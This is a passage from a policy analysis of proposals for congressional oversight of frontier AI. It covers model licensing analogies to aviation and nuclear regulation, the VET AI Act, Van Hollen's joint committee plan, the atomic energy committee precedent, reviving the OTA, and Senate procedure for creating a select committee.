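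To address this, the framework would have federal agencies and national laboratories publish a hazard scale within six months. Supporters of licensing could add that aviation standards were also crude at first, and that the FAA still writes special conditions when it encounters something new. I find this historical argument only partly convincing, because aviation improved its standards by studying crashes.

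Regulators would want to learn about the worst AI failures some other way. A six-month deadline can get a scale published, but meeting the deadline doesn't show that the scale predicts real harm.

Changes after release cause a different problem. An airliner's design stays mostly the same for years, while an AI company may adjust a model, its instructions or its filters every few weeks. If every adjustment required a new approval, the company would either stop fixing faults or ignore the rule.

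A nuclear reactor's owner can make some changes without asking the NRC if the changes pass written screening questions and the owner keeps records for inspectors. Bigger changes need permission. An AI law could copy this, letting a company correct a rude chatbot freely but requiring a new test when it gives an agent access to more powerful tools. The weakness is that the company does the screening and could underestimate the risk of a change, as Boeing did with MCAS.

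Internal use is the hardest case for the airplane approach. In the example, the company finished its model in March, and its engineers could spend the next two months using it to write code and design its successor. An approval required only before a product "can go into service" would come too late to affect that work. This is a problem for Hickenlooper's comparison because the self-improvement that worries him would happen mostly inside companies.

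Lorica considers it more practical, at least in principle, to make companies evaluate internal models before using them to develop new ones, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model is safe enough. The FAA requires an experimental certificate even for test flights, and a reactor's owner needs permission before construction starts. Following these precedents, Congress could require a limited approval for internal use and a fuller one for release. It would still have to answer Lorica's questions, and it would need inspectors with access to work that companies keep secret.

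### Who should give the approval

Some critics reject the idea of a federal approver altogether. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans wait in line for a driver's license. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aviation is a good example, but airliners stay in production for decades, so a manufacturer can recover the cost of a long approval, while an AI model may be out of date within a year. Many models would be out of date before they completed a process even a quarter as long as the FAA's.

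Political control is a separate worry. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator controlled by the White House. Another option is a body like FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that the industry and the administration could soon agree on something similar, and that its success would depend on its design. Such a body could hire experts more easily than a federal agency can, but it would recreate the main danger of the 737 MAX case if the companies it supervised had too much influence over it.

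### Hickenlooper's own bill is much milder

Hickenlooper's record is a better guide to what he wants than two sentences from an interview. Since 2024 his main idea for AI safety has been outside evaluation, and his bill on the subject would not require it.

When Hickenlooper announced the VET AI Act, he planned for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, to write guidelines for "the certification of third-party evaluators" (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper's *Auditors would verify risk management claims of AI companies*). By the time he and Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, introduced the bill, his office was describing them as guidelines for the evaluators' work, without the word "certification." The Senate Commerce Committee approved that version, but it died when the Congress ended.

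The two senators introduced a new version of their bill on July 31, 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) would give NIST a year to publish voluntary guidelines for testing AI systems and require a review at least every two years. The guidelines would recommend when and how often a company should test a system, and what information it should give the testers. They could not require any specific solution.

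Under the bill, an independent evaluator can't share owners or employees with the company it evaluates, must show financial independence from it, and must have relevant expertise. The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA would not have qualified. It isn't clear whether an evaluator that earned most of its income from one AI company's fees would qualify.

The bill would provide advice on the standard, the tester and the trigger for retesting listed in the table above, but no one would have to approve a model before release. A company could skip the evaluation, or fail it, and release the model anyway. Senator Shelley Moore Capito presented this as an advantage, saying that the guidelines would help "systems that choose to adopt them", according to her office.

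It would also be slow. After NIST published the guidelines, the commerce secretary would have 90 days to set up a committee on evaluators' qualifications, and the committee would then have a year to report. If the bill became law in January 2027, the committee's recommendations might not arrive until spring 2029, after the 120th Congress ends.

Voluntary guidelines could still be a useful first step. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country shouldn't accept AI's high-stakes outputs without evidence that others can verify. Shared methods and qualified testers would help provide that evidence, and a later law could make the tests compulsory. Hickenlooper does not say in his letter whether third-party evaluation should be mandatory. Some current bills would require evaluation or approval, so he will probably have to take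 a position on that in 2027.

### Four senators proposed licensing in 2024

Other senators have already made a proposal closer to the airplane comparison. In April 2024, Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and independent Angus King of Maine proposed federal oversight of the most advanced AI models. They sent their framework to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Reed's office.

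It covered only extreme risks, namely that AI could help someone carry out a biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear attack. It applied only to models more advanced than any that existed at the time. Within those limits, it was far stronger than the VET AI Act. Developers would have had to guard against the four risks and get a license before releasing a model, and sellers of large amounts of AI computing hardware would have had reporting duties. The senators left open whether a new agency, an existing one or a coordinating body should be in charge.

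The framework covered development as well as release, which addressed one of the problems in the worked example. It did not settle the standard, and it barely addressed the risk Hickenlooper raised in Detroit, that of a model acting dangerously on its own. The four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, turned the idea into a bill in December 2024. That Congress ended about two weeks later without acting on it, and Romney retired.

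## Van Hollen's plan for a joint House and Senate committee

Van Hollen answered Hickenlooper within three days, in a three-page letter dated November 22 that set out an AI agenda "in three buckets". As majority leader, he would pass bills that already had support in both parties, create a bipartisan joint committee with the House, and get existing committees to oversee the industry more closely. Bot Mutiny's *Van Hollen AI Plan* (2026), an article on a small AI news site, quotes much of the letter.

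The first bucket holds bills on electricity costs, scams, outside evaluation, liability and export controls. Van Hollen wanted Congress to enact "basic safety measures" in the first 100 days, presumably by mid-April 2027. None of these bills would have to wait for the joint committee, even if it took six months to hire staff. Giella reported that Van Hollen wanted enforceable guardrails immediately and a long-term framework later. The committee would mostly work on the framework. Hickenlooper's letter doesn't divide the work this way.

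The 100-day goal still looks very optimistic. Bot Mutiny points out that the letter has no bill text, cost estimate or penalties, and names no agency to enforce the rules. Any law would also need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

Van Hollen wanted a joint committee mainly because AI touches the work of every standing committee in the Senate. It would hear from a range of experts, coordinate the response and develop bipartisan bills. Its most urgent topic would be recursive self-improvement. Giella writes that he called for a ban, but in the passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, he only asked the committee to "examine whether to prohibit" it. He similarly said in a video that "we need to consider banning" it, according to the transcript in 977 The Bay's *Van Hollen Calls on Senate to Act on AI*. Hickenlooper's position is almost identical.

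### Van Hollen's complaint about the Senate floor

Van Hollen said that the Senate "moves like a glacier" and that the country needs "a Senate that's equal to the AI age", Popli reported. As an example, his letter cites the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would stop the largest online platforms from favoring their own products over their rivals'. He described it as the kind of bipartisan bill that deserves a vote of the full Senate, and wrote that "one person should not have the power to stop it."

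He didn't name the person, but his colleagues would have known who it was. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 16 to 6 in January 2022, and Schumer, then the majority leader, never brought it to the floor.

The example supports changing the Senate's floor procedures much better than it supports creating a new committee, because the bill had already cleared committee. A joint committee on technology could have held more hearings and written a better draft, but the bill would still have stalled after leaving committee.

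### What the House would add, and what it would delay

Congress can create a joint committee by law or by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers adopt but the president doesn't sign. Senators can filibuster either one. Like Hickenlooper's committee, Van Hollen's would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, but it would also need a majority in the House.

The usual joint committee has little power over legislation. The Joint Economic Committee, for example, can't report bills, so members must take any idea for one to another committee. Congress created it by law in 1946. It has ten senators and ten representatives, and the chairmanship alternates between the chambers (Joint Economic Committee, 2024). At a hearing on AI in June 2024, it heard from four experts on subjects that included automating health care paperwork and training language models on the Energy Department's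 scientific data, according to Miller (2024), in *Transcript*. Sen. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Rep. David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, was vice chair.

The two parties shared the top posts in 2024 because each controlled one chamber. Democrats will control both in 2027, so they would probably hold both top posts on a joint AI committee unless its founding resolution gave Republicans one. Van Hollen called for a bipartisan committee, but the published parts of his plan do not specify whether Republicans would get one of the posts.

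In a joint committee, senators and representatives would hear the same witnesses and argue over the same draft, so they should have fewer differences to settle at the end. AI companies would also answer one set of questions instead of two.

A joint committee would take time to set up. Schumer and Jeffries would have to agree on its size, budget, chair and subpoena rules, and House committee chairs would have as much reason as Senate ones to protect their jurisdiction. If the two leaders wanted the committee badly, they could settle all this before January 3. Otherwise the talks could easily run past Van Hollen's first 100 days.

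Congress has sometimes given a temporary joint committee much more power. In 2011 it created one to cut the federal deficit, with six members from each party. If seven of the 12 had agreed on a bill by November 23, both chambers would have had to vote on it within a month, without amendments or a filibuster, but the committee never agreed on one. Two more temporary joint committees, on pensions and on the budget process, needed a majority of each party's members to approve a bill, and both failed in 2018.

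The 2011 rules come closer than an ordinary joint committee to solving the problem Van Hollen complained about, because no leader could have kept the bill off the floor. But he does not seem to have asked for similar rules. The Center for American Progress wants a joint select committee, the same general type as the 2011 one. A guaranteed vote would make it far more useful, but would also make Republicans more reluctant to let Democrats create it.

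### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

One permanent joint committee, on atomic energy, did write laws. In October 1945, two months after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the Senate set up a special committee of the type Hickenlooper favors, led by Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat. Its members drafted the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which became law in less than a year. The act put nuclear technology under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and created a joint committee, the type Van Hollen favors, to oversee it.

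The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five from each chamber could belong to the same party. Both chambers sent it every bill that was mainly about atomic energy. Its members could report the same bill to the House and the Senate, and when the chambers passed different versions, its members usually negotiated the compromise.

The committee also had unusually good information because the AEC was legally required to keep it "fully and currently informed". Members didn't have to discover a program before they could ask about it. From 1954 the AEC needed the committee's bills to authorize its construction projects, and from 1963 to authorize its whole budget.

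Members used these powers to make policy. McMahon and his colleagues pressed President Harry Truman to develop the hydrogen bomb, and the committee protected Hyman Rickover, the officer behind the nuclear submarine, when the Navy was ready to retire him. The committee also wrote the 1954 law that allowed private reactors and the 1957 Price-Anderson Act, which capped the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at $560 million. In their 1963 study of the committee, Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal judged it probably the most powerful in the history of Congress.

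Critics came to see the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as a booster for the nuclear industry. Several of its leading members represented states with large nuclear sites, such as New Mexico, Washington and Tennessee. They wanted nuclear power to succeed and often complained that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was building reactors too slowly. The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the committee was comfortable with that for most of its existence.

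The charge is fair on the whole, though the committee sometimes challenged the agency. In 1956 the AEC approved construction of the Fermi reactor near Detroit despite its safety advisers' doubts and withheld their report from the public. Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, who chaired the committee, was furious. The committee used the 1957 law to make such reports public and to require hearings on reactor licenses. These provisions were its best known act of oversight, but the same law also contained the liability cap, a large favor to the industry.

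By the early 1970s many more Americans were worried about radiation and reactor accidents. Opponents of nuclear power made little progress in Congress because the bills they wanted went to the joint committee, which disagreed with them. Congress split up the AEC in 1974, separating regulation from promotion. In January 1977 the House took away the joint committee's right to handle bills. The Senate did the same a month later, and Congress abolished the committee that year. Several standing committees divided up its work.

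### How far the nuclear precedent applies to AI

A joint committee can write major laws if both chambers agree to send it the bills, as they did with the atomic energy committee. Van Hollen's plan probably wouldn't give a joint committee that role, because he wanted to "empower" the existing committees, which would be hard to do while taking bills away from them. Atomic energy was also a new subject in 1946, and few committee chairs had spent years working on it, whereas dozens of members of Congress now have their own AI bills.

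A bigger difference is who holds the information. In 1946 the government owned the reactors and the bomb material, so one public agency knew nearly everything the committee might want to ask about. Private companies hold the equivalent knowledge about AI. Congress could require them by law to keep a committee fully and currently informed, which may be the most useful idea to borrow from 1946. Without such a law, a joint AI committee would depend on subpoenas, which work well only when members already know what to ask for.

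The risk of growing too close applies fairly well to an AI committee. Many members of Congress now want to stay ahead of China, just as members of the atomic energy committee wanted to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. An AI committee would also attract members from states with AI companies or large data centers. Some of them would want strict rules, but the nuclear case suggests members who spend years on a technology tend to become attached to it.

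Van Hollen's third bucket would provide some protection. If Judiciary and Commerce kept their own powers over AI, critics who failed to persuade the joint committee could try one of those. But a committee that shares its subject with a dozen others can't act as quickly as the atomic energy committee did. That committee was both effective and hard to challenge because it had no competition.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

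Van Hollen also wants to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a congressional agency that explained science and technology to members. Congress created it in 1972, and it opened in 1974.

Committee chairs requested studies from the office, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, decided which to approve. The staff brought in outside scientists, industry representatives and other interested people to advise on the work and criticize drafts. The finished report usually compared several options and left the choice to Congress. The office produced about 750 reports and papers, with roughly 200 employees and a budget that reached about $22 million a year.

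Some of them changed policy. In 1983 the office found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and five years later Congress banned most private employers from doing so.

Republicans stopped funding the office in 1995, after they won control of Congress and promised to cut its own spending first. They argued that the office's reports took too long and that other agencies could do the work. Some also thought the office was biased toward Democrats, partly because in the 1980s it had doubted that President Ronald Reagan's missile defense program would work. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) blames House Speaker Newt Gingrich and says the closure advanced "deference to private industry". This account is partisan and leaves out Republicans who tried to save the office, such as Amo Houghton of New York. But Moran makes a good point that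 members lost a source of technical advice that didn't come from the companies. By Moran's figures, six of the largest technology companies together employ two lobbyists for every three members of Congress.

Reviving the office would be easier than creating a committee in one respect, because Congress never repealed the 1972 law and only has to provide the money. A spending bill still faces the same 60-vote threshold, though. The next funding deadline is December 11, and Xinhua's *Chuck Schumer re-elected as Senate Democratic leader in closed-door meeting* (2026) reports that Democrats are under pressure to use it to restrict spending on the war against Iran. An advisory office is unlikely to get much attention in that fight. House Democrats tried to restart the office with $6 million in 2019, but the final law didn't include the money.

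Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), already has a science and technology team, which it enlarged in 2019. Bot Mutiny reports that GAO testers recently got four leading chatbots to plan attacks, although all four resisted at first. People want a revived OTA to do this sort of hands-on work, but expanding the GAO team might be quicker than reviving the OTA.

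Expert staff would meet much of the need that a new committee is supposed to meet. The strongest argument for a select committee is expertise, and an office that served every committee would share its experts more widely than a select committee would. It would also avoid the fight over jurisdiction. But the old office's full studies often took around two years, and by then a report on a particular AI model would be largely out of date. A new office would have to write short papers in weeks, which would leave less time for the outside review that made the old reports credible.

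Experts also can't schedule a vote or make a company cooperate. The 1972 law does let the office's board issue subpoenas by majority vote. But the parties have equal numbers on the board, so a subpoena would need votes from both, and the board would probably issue one only when the case was overwhelming.

Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, suggests getting expertise from a bipartisan commission of public and private members, like the one that studied the September 11 attacks. Baird argues that a commission can build agreement quickly. But Congress created the September 11 commission in November 2002 and passed the main law based on its work in December 2004. On the same schedule, an AI commission would not lead to a law until about the end of the 120th Congress. Like Van Hollen, Baird would not make the first rules wait for the new body. She would take some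 steps right away, including placing independent reviewers inside AI companies.

### Whether anyone has taken up the plan

Van Hollen lost the leadership vote nine days after he wrote the letter, and neither Schumer nor Jeffries appears to have endorsed a joint committee since then. Schumer's spokesperson responded to the plan on November 23, telling Giella that Schumer had been working with incoming committee chairs for months on an AI agenda so that Democrats could "hit the ground running" in January. That suggests Schumer expects to work through the existing committees.

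His past choices are consistent with this. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, which he led with three other senators, acknowledged in its 2024 roadmap that AI doesn't fit neatly into any one committee's jurisdiction. Its members took this as a reason to hold briefings for all senators and complement the existing committees' work, rather than to argue for a new committee.

In September, Jeffries said that lawmakers need to "act urgently" on AI, according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). Because he said this more than two months before Van Hollen's letter, it is weak evidence of whether he would want to share a committee with the Senate.

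Parts of the plan could still survive. ABC News reported that Schumer and Van Hollen both said after the vote that they were ready to work together, and Van Hollen, like any senator, can introduce a resolution for a joint committee in January. The OTA may have better prospects than the joint committee because committee chairs would lose nothing by it.

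## The case for leaving AI to the existing committees

Committee chairs stand to lose from a select committee, and complaints began a day after Hickenlooper's letter. The Associated Press reported on November 20 that some incoming Democratic chairs were uneasy about the idea. Ron Wyden of Oregon, in line to chair the Finance Committee, wanted specifics. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee until January 3, reportedly said that moving the issue "makes no sense."

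Some of the objecting senators are surely protecting their committees' jurisdiction, but they can still be right. Wyden's request is the mildest of the objections and the hardest to answer. Hickenlooper's assurance that a new panel would complement the others leaves open whether it could receive bills. Finance would lose very little if it couldn't, but if it could, a bill on how Medicare uses AI might go to either committee, and somebody would have to decide which.

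Cruz has his own AI plans to protect. In September 2025 he released a "light-touch" framework for AI that could override state rules, along with a draft bill for a regulatory "sandbox", according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). A sandbox lets companies try out products under relaxed rules. Cruz loses the Commerce chair in January but will probably stay on as the committee's top Republican, and senators would negotiate over both ideas there. A select committee could move those talks to a committee he doesn't sit on. His motive doesn't make him wrong, and Democrats can't ignore him because they need some Republican votes to create the select committee.

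### Eight committees and their likely chairs

The table lists what eight of the most important committees handle and the Democrat in line to chair each. Democrats normally choose the most senior member who wants the job, subject to the caucus's approval.

| Committee | Main AI subjects | In line to chair in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Technical standards and model testing, consumer protection, self-driving cars | Maria Cantwell, Washington |
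| Judiciary | Copyright, antitrust, lawsuits over harm, criminal law | Sheldon Whitehouse, Rhode Island |
| Intelligence | Spy agencies' use of AI, foreign theft of models | Mark Warner, Virginia |
| Armed Services | Autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's AI purchases | Jack Reed, Rhode Island |
| Banking | Export controls on chips, AI in lending and trading | Elizabeth Warren, Massachusetts |
| Finance | Chip tariffs, data center tax breaks, Medicare, unemployment insurance | Ron Wyden, Oregon |
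| Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Federal agencies' own AI, cyber defense | Maggie Hassan, New Hampshire |
| Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions | Workplaces, schools, AI medical devices | Bernie Sanders, Vermont |

Whitehouse and Hassan are the least certain names. By seniority, they would succeed Dick Durbin of Illinois and Gary Peters of Michigan, the retiring top Democrats on Judiciary and Homeland Security. But Whitehouse already leads the Democrats on Environment and Public Works, and he can't chair both that committee and Judiciary.

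If AI puts a lot of people out of work, many of them will turn first to unemployment insurance, which falls under the Finance Committee rather than the labor committee. Wyden helped negotiate the extra $600 a week that Congress added to unemployment benefits in 2020. Staff on a new AI panel would have to learn how unemployment insurance works or ask Wyden's staff to explain it.

Several of these senators have also worked on AI for years. Reed and Hassan sponsored the 2024 bill to license the most advanced models. Cantwell cosponsors Hickenlooper's bill on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2019, Wyden first introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make companies study the effects of automated systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job or a home. That bill went to Commerce, so Wyden already depends on another chair for his best-known AI proposal.

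### Why a new panel would start behind

By mid-September, members of the two chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, Bullis (2026) wrote in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Days after the election, lawmakers and aides were promising many more for January, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). A select committee could hold hearings on all of them, but the standing committees are better equipped to turn the good ones into law.

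One reason is that most AI bills amend laws that have little to do with AI. A bill on chip exports amends the 2018 export control law, which Banking's lawyers know well, and a bill on AI and copyright amends the copyright code, which Judiciary's lawyers know well. An expert on language models who has never read either law could explain the technology to those lawyers but probably shouldn't write the amendment.

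Standing committees also consider the president's nominees. The nominee to run export controls at the Commerce Department has to go through the Banking Committee, and the nominee for commerce secretary has to go through the Commerce Committee. Senators on those committees can ask nominees for commitments on AI before voting, which is useful when the House or the president won't accept a new law. A select committee would have this leverage only if the Senate gave it nominations too, and no committee chair will volunteer to give those up.

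Armed Services has an even more valuable asset in the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year since 1961. Members attach all sorts of measures to it because it is so likely to become law, and much of the AI legislation Congress has enacted passed as part of it. In December 2023, Congress used it to order a program that rewards outsiders for finding flaws in the Pentagon's AI models. A year later, members used it to set a policy that AI must not weaken human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The bill enacted in December 2025 restricted American investment in Chinese AI and created a Pentagon committee to study the arrival of far more capable systems.

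Hendrix and Jackson record that members were fighting over export controls in the next defense bill when Jeffries attacked Nvidia on November 23. A select committee would have no annual bill of its own, so to get a rule enacted quickly, its members would have to ask Reed for space in the defense bill, which any senator can already do.

It is also unclear who would sit on the new panel. Fifteen senators, including Hickenlooper, attended a Commerce subcommittee hearing on the administration's AI plans in September 2025, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2025). That is more than half of the full committee and an unusually high turnout, since senators often stay only long enough to ask a question. Many of them would want seats on a select committee, and would then have two sets of AI hearings to attend and less time for each.

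AI hearings already overlap. In one week in May 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from OpenAI's chief executive, and the Senate Homeland Security Committee and a House Judiciary subcommittee also held AI hearings, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers suggest agency to supervise artificial intelligence* (2023). Congress still hasn't created that agency. Advocates of a select committee can fairly cite this as a sign that the Senate's work on AI is scattered. But a new panel would reduce the overlap only if the other committees stopped holding AI hearings, which they would have no reason to do.

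### The Nvidia inquiry

The Nvidia case shows the advantage of having committees already at work, because a committee that still had to hire a staff director could not have kept up with events. When Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on November 23, he was already due to give an interview to three House committees on December 1 and to testify before Senate Banking on December 3, according to Hendrix and Jackson. A spokesperson for House Intelligence said the reinstatement "changes nothing" about the interview. Nvidia's board said it had "received input from senior levels" of the government, so members of both parties now wanted to know who had given that input and whether the company had obeyed export controls.

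The committees had more trouble with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He came off the witness list for the December 3 hearing, and senators then expected him at a public hearing on December 10. On December 2 he agreed to a closed-door interview with the Banking Committee instead (Zimmermann, *Lutnick agrees to closed-door Senate banking committee interview*, 2026). Cantwell then asked the Banking and Commerce committees to question him jointly in public on December 17 (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing*, 2026).

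Cantwell had a good reason to involve both committees. The Banking Committee handles export controls, but the Commerce Department, which enforces them, answers to the Commerce Committee on most other matters. A select committee could cover the whole subject, but so could a joint hearing, which needs only the agreement of the two chairs. Both chairs are Republicans until January. After that the decision will probably belong to Warren and Cantwell, who have been pressing for answers, so the change of majority should remove most of the difficulty in getting them from Lutnick.

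The inquiry is a favorable example for the existing committees, though, because it concerns one company, a recent event and a law that Banking already oversees. The question of whether a laboratory should let its AI design the next model is much harder to assign to a committee, and none has treated it with the same urgency.

### What Schumer has promised for January

Schumer does not appear to have publicly answered Hickenlooper's letter. The closest thing to an answer is a statement about Van Hollen's plan that a spokesperson gave Giella on November 23. Besides mentioning the work with incoming chairs, the spokesperson promised "comprehensive legislation" on the risks to national security, workers and consumers, while keeping the United States ahead in innovation. The spokesperson said the effort would use the work of members across the caucus, but did not mention a new committee.

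The spokesperson promised a fast start in January but not a finished bill. That plan is still more definite than a select committee would allow, because drafting has supposedly begun.

A comprehensive bill creates a problem for the existing committees, because the Senate would probably send it to Commerce alone. The majority and minority leaders can jointly move to send it to several committees, but that requires a Republican leader's cooperation. Committees usually avoid this problem by each writing their own part, and the majority leader then combines the parts on the floor.

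Schumer did this in 2021, when he combined a science bill that had gone through Commerce with work from Foreign Relations, Homeland Security and other committees. The Senate, then split 50–50, passed the package 68–32. A narrower version became the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022, about 16 months after the science bill was introduced. An AI bill introduced in January 2027 and moving at the same speed would become law around May 2028, more than half a year before that Congress ends.

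This is the best precedent for Schumer's plan, but it makes the plan look easier to pass than it is. The 2022 law gave chipmakers about $52 billion, whereas the AI bill would presumably place new duties on some of the richest companies in the world. Republicans are much more likely to vote for subsidizing factories than for government inspection of AI companies.

Recent talks show how hard it is for senators to agree on AI safety rules. In September they were discussing a "duty of care" for AI developers, under which the commerce secretary could ask for proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). Two weeks later the bipartisan talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks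 stall out in Senate* (2026)). The proposal may be even harder to agree on now, because it would give the new power to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, whom Democrats want to investigate.

A select committee wouldn't end that disagreement. It might give the negotiators a regular place to meet, but senators who want a deal can already meet without one.

### The 2023 forums and the 2024 roadmap

Schumer has also tried something close to the current plan on AI itself. Good Morning America (2023) reported that in June 2023 he urged committee chairs to work with their top Republicans and start drafting rules, and announced a series of expert forums to help them. He said AI was changing so quickly that it called for a new approach.

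The nine AI Insight Forums ran from September to December 2023 and covered subjects including jobs, elections, copyright, privacy, national security and extreme risks. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman came to the first one, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and more than 60 senators. When Schumer asked the guests whether government had a role in regulating AI, everyone raised a hand. Warren and Republican Josh Hawley both objected to holding the first forum behind closed doors.

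In May 2024 Schumer and the other three members of the working group, Mike Rounds, Todd Young and Martin Heinrich, published their roadmap. Its largest figure was a goal of at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defense. Hickok and Rotenberg complain that it said little about guardrails and mentioned data centers once. The first complaint is a bit harsh, since the roadmap did raise bans on some uses of AI, but it is easy for a leader to raise an idea and hand it to a committee.

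Congress never provided the $32 billion, and the bills did only a little better. The table lists some of the main ones.

| Bill's subject | In committee | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate images posted without consent, including AI fakes | Commerce approved it in July 2024 | Law in May 2025 |
| Children's safety online | Commerce approved it in July 2023 | Senate passed it 91–3; no House vote |
| Deceptive AI in elections and political ads | Rules approved two bills in May 2024 | A senator blocked them on the floor |
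| Transparency and accountability for higher-risk AI | Commerce approved it in July 2024 | No floor vote |
| Guidelines for outside evaluation | Commerce approved it in July 2024 | No floor vote |

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, sponsored it. The Senate first passed it in December 2024, too late for the House to act, and passed it again two months later. Cruz therefore has some grounds for thinking his committee can handle AI.

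### Who was to blame for the rest

Schumer blamed Senate Republicans, who he said had walked away from negotiations on bipartisan AI bills. This explanation has considerable merit. Democrats had only 51 seats in their caucus, so they needed nine Republicans to end a filibuster, and Republicans controlled the House. In 2027 Democrats will control the House and will need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, but they will also need Trump's signature.

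Hickok and Rotenberg argue that secrecy contributed to the failure because the press and the public learned little about the proposals. That may be true of the broader bills, but it is a poor explanation for the election bills. Klobuchar, who chaired the Rules Committee, held a public hearing on AI and elections in September 2023 and a public markup the following May. In July she asked the full Senate to pass the bills by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, objected.

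Schumer could have tried to force a vote, but he does not appear to have scheduled one on either bill. A cloture vote can take several days of floor time, and he spent much of late 2024 confirming judges. That was defensible because a president of his own party was about to leave office. But the leader's scheduling is still partly to blame, and a select committee would not control it.

The forums also caused delay. Eleven months passed between Schumer's first instructions to the chairs and the roadmap, and by then the Congress had less than eight months left, interrupted by a presidential election. A select committee that studies AI and then sends recommendations to the chairs would repeat that sequence, even if it worked in public and had subpoena power. The 2023 effort is therefore at least as much evidence against a committee that only makes recommendations as against the existing committees.

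Congress has passed AI laws on subjects that existing committees already handled, such as weapons, investment in China and abusive images, but it has set no binding safety rules for companies building frontier models. That record is awkward for those who would leave AI to the existing committees. The Commerce Committee did approve two relevant bills in 2024, so the committees weren't simply neglecting the subject, but neither bill required a company to get outside approval for a model. The 2024 licensing bill that Reed and Hassan sponsored would have required it, but the bill came too late for any committee to consider.

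Schumer's 2026 statement also leaves out his 2023 instruction that the chairs draft with their top Republicans. It mentions only Democratic chairs and members of the caucus. If they really are drafting without Republicans, they may have a bill in January that all 56 caucus members like but that can't get past a filibuster. The top Republican on Commerce will probably be Cruz, and they could start by asking him what he would accept.

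## What powers a select committee could be given

Wyden wanted specifics because a select committee has only the powers the Senate writes into its founding resolution. The Select Committee on Intelligence, which the Senate created in 1976 through Senate Resolution 400, is a good model of a strong committee. The Special Committee on Aging, which studies the problems of older Americans, is much weaker.

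### Creating the committee

To create a select committee, a senator starts by submitting a simple resolution, which normally goes to committee first. *Committees* (1992), a chapter of the standard guide to Senate precedents, cites a 1949 ruling by the presiding officer that a resolution to set up an investigation should go to the committee that handles the subject, and then to the Committee on Rules and Administration. For AI, the first committee could well be Commerce, whose chair would then decide whether to support creating a rival committee.

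Sponsors might avoid the Commerce Committee by presenting the resolution as a change to how the Senate organizes its committees, which is the Rules Committee's responsibility. S.Res. 445, a 2004 resolution that strengthened the Intelligence Committee, went straight to Rules.

The number of votes needed to end floor debate depends on how the sponsors write the resolution. Rundquist and Davis (2004) explain in *S.Res. 445*, a report for Congress's research agency, that ending debate on a change to the Senate's standing rules normally takes 67 votes. A free-standing resolution can have nearly the same effect but needs only 60 votes to end debate. The drafters of the 2004 resolution chose the 60-vote form, and supporters of an AI committee would surely do the same.

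| Route | Votes needed to end a filibuster | Republicans needed if all 56 Democratic caucus members agree |
|---|---|---|
| Free-standing resolution | 60 | 4 |
| Amendment to the standing rules | 67, if all senators vote | 11 |
| Part of the January organizing deal | 60 | 4 |
| Unanimous consent | None | None, but any senator can object |

Once debate ends, a simple majority can adopt any of these. Democrats could also try to lower the 60-vote threshold by overturning a precedent with a simple majority, as both parties have done for nominations, but they seem unlikely to do that for a committee.

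The third route involves the resolutions the Senate adopts each January after an election to set the size of its committees and name their members. On January 4, 1995, for example, the new Republican majority proposed raising Judiciary from 14 seats to 18 and used a separate resolution to name its own members (Congressional Record (1995)). These resolutions fill existing committees, but leaders could add one that creates an AI committee. A deal between Schumer and the Republican leader would probably let all of them pass without a vote.

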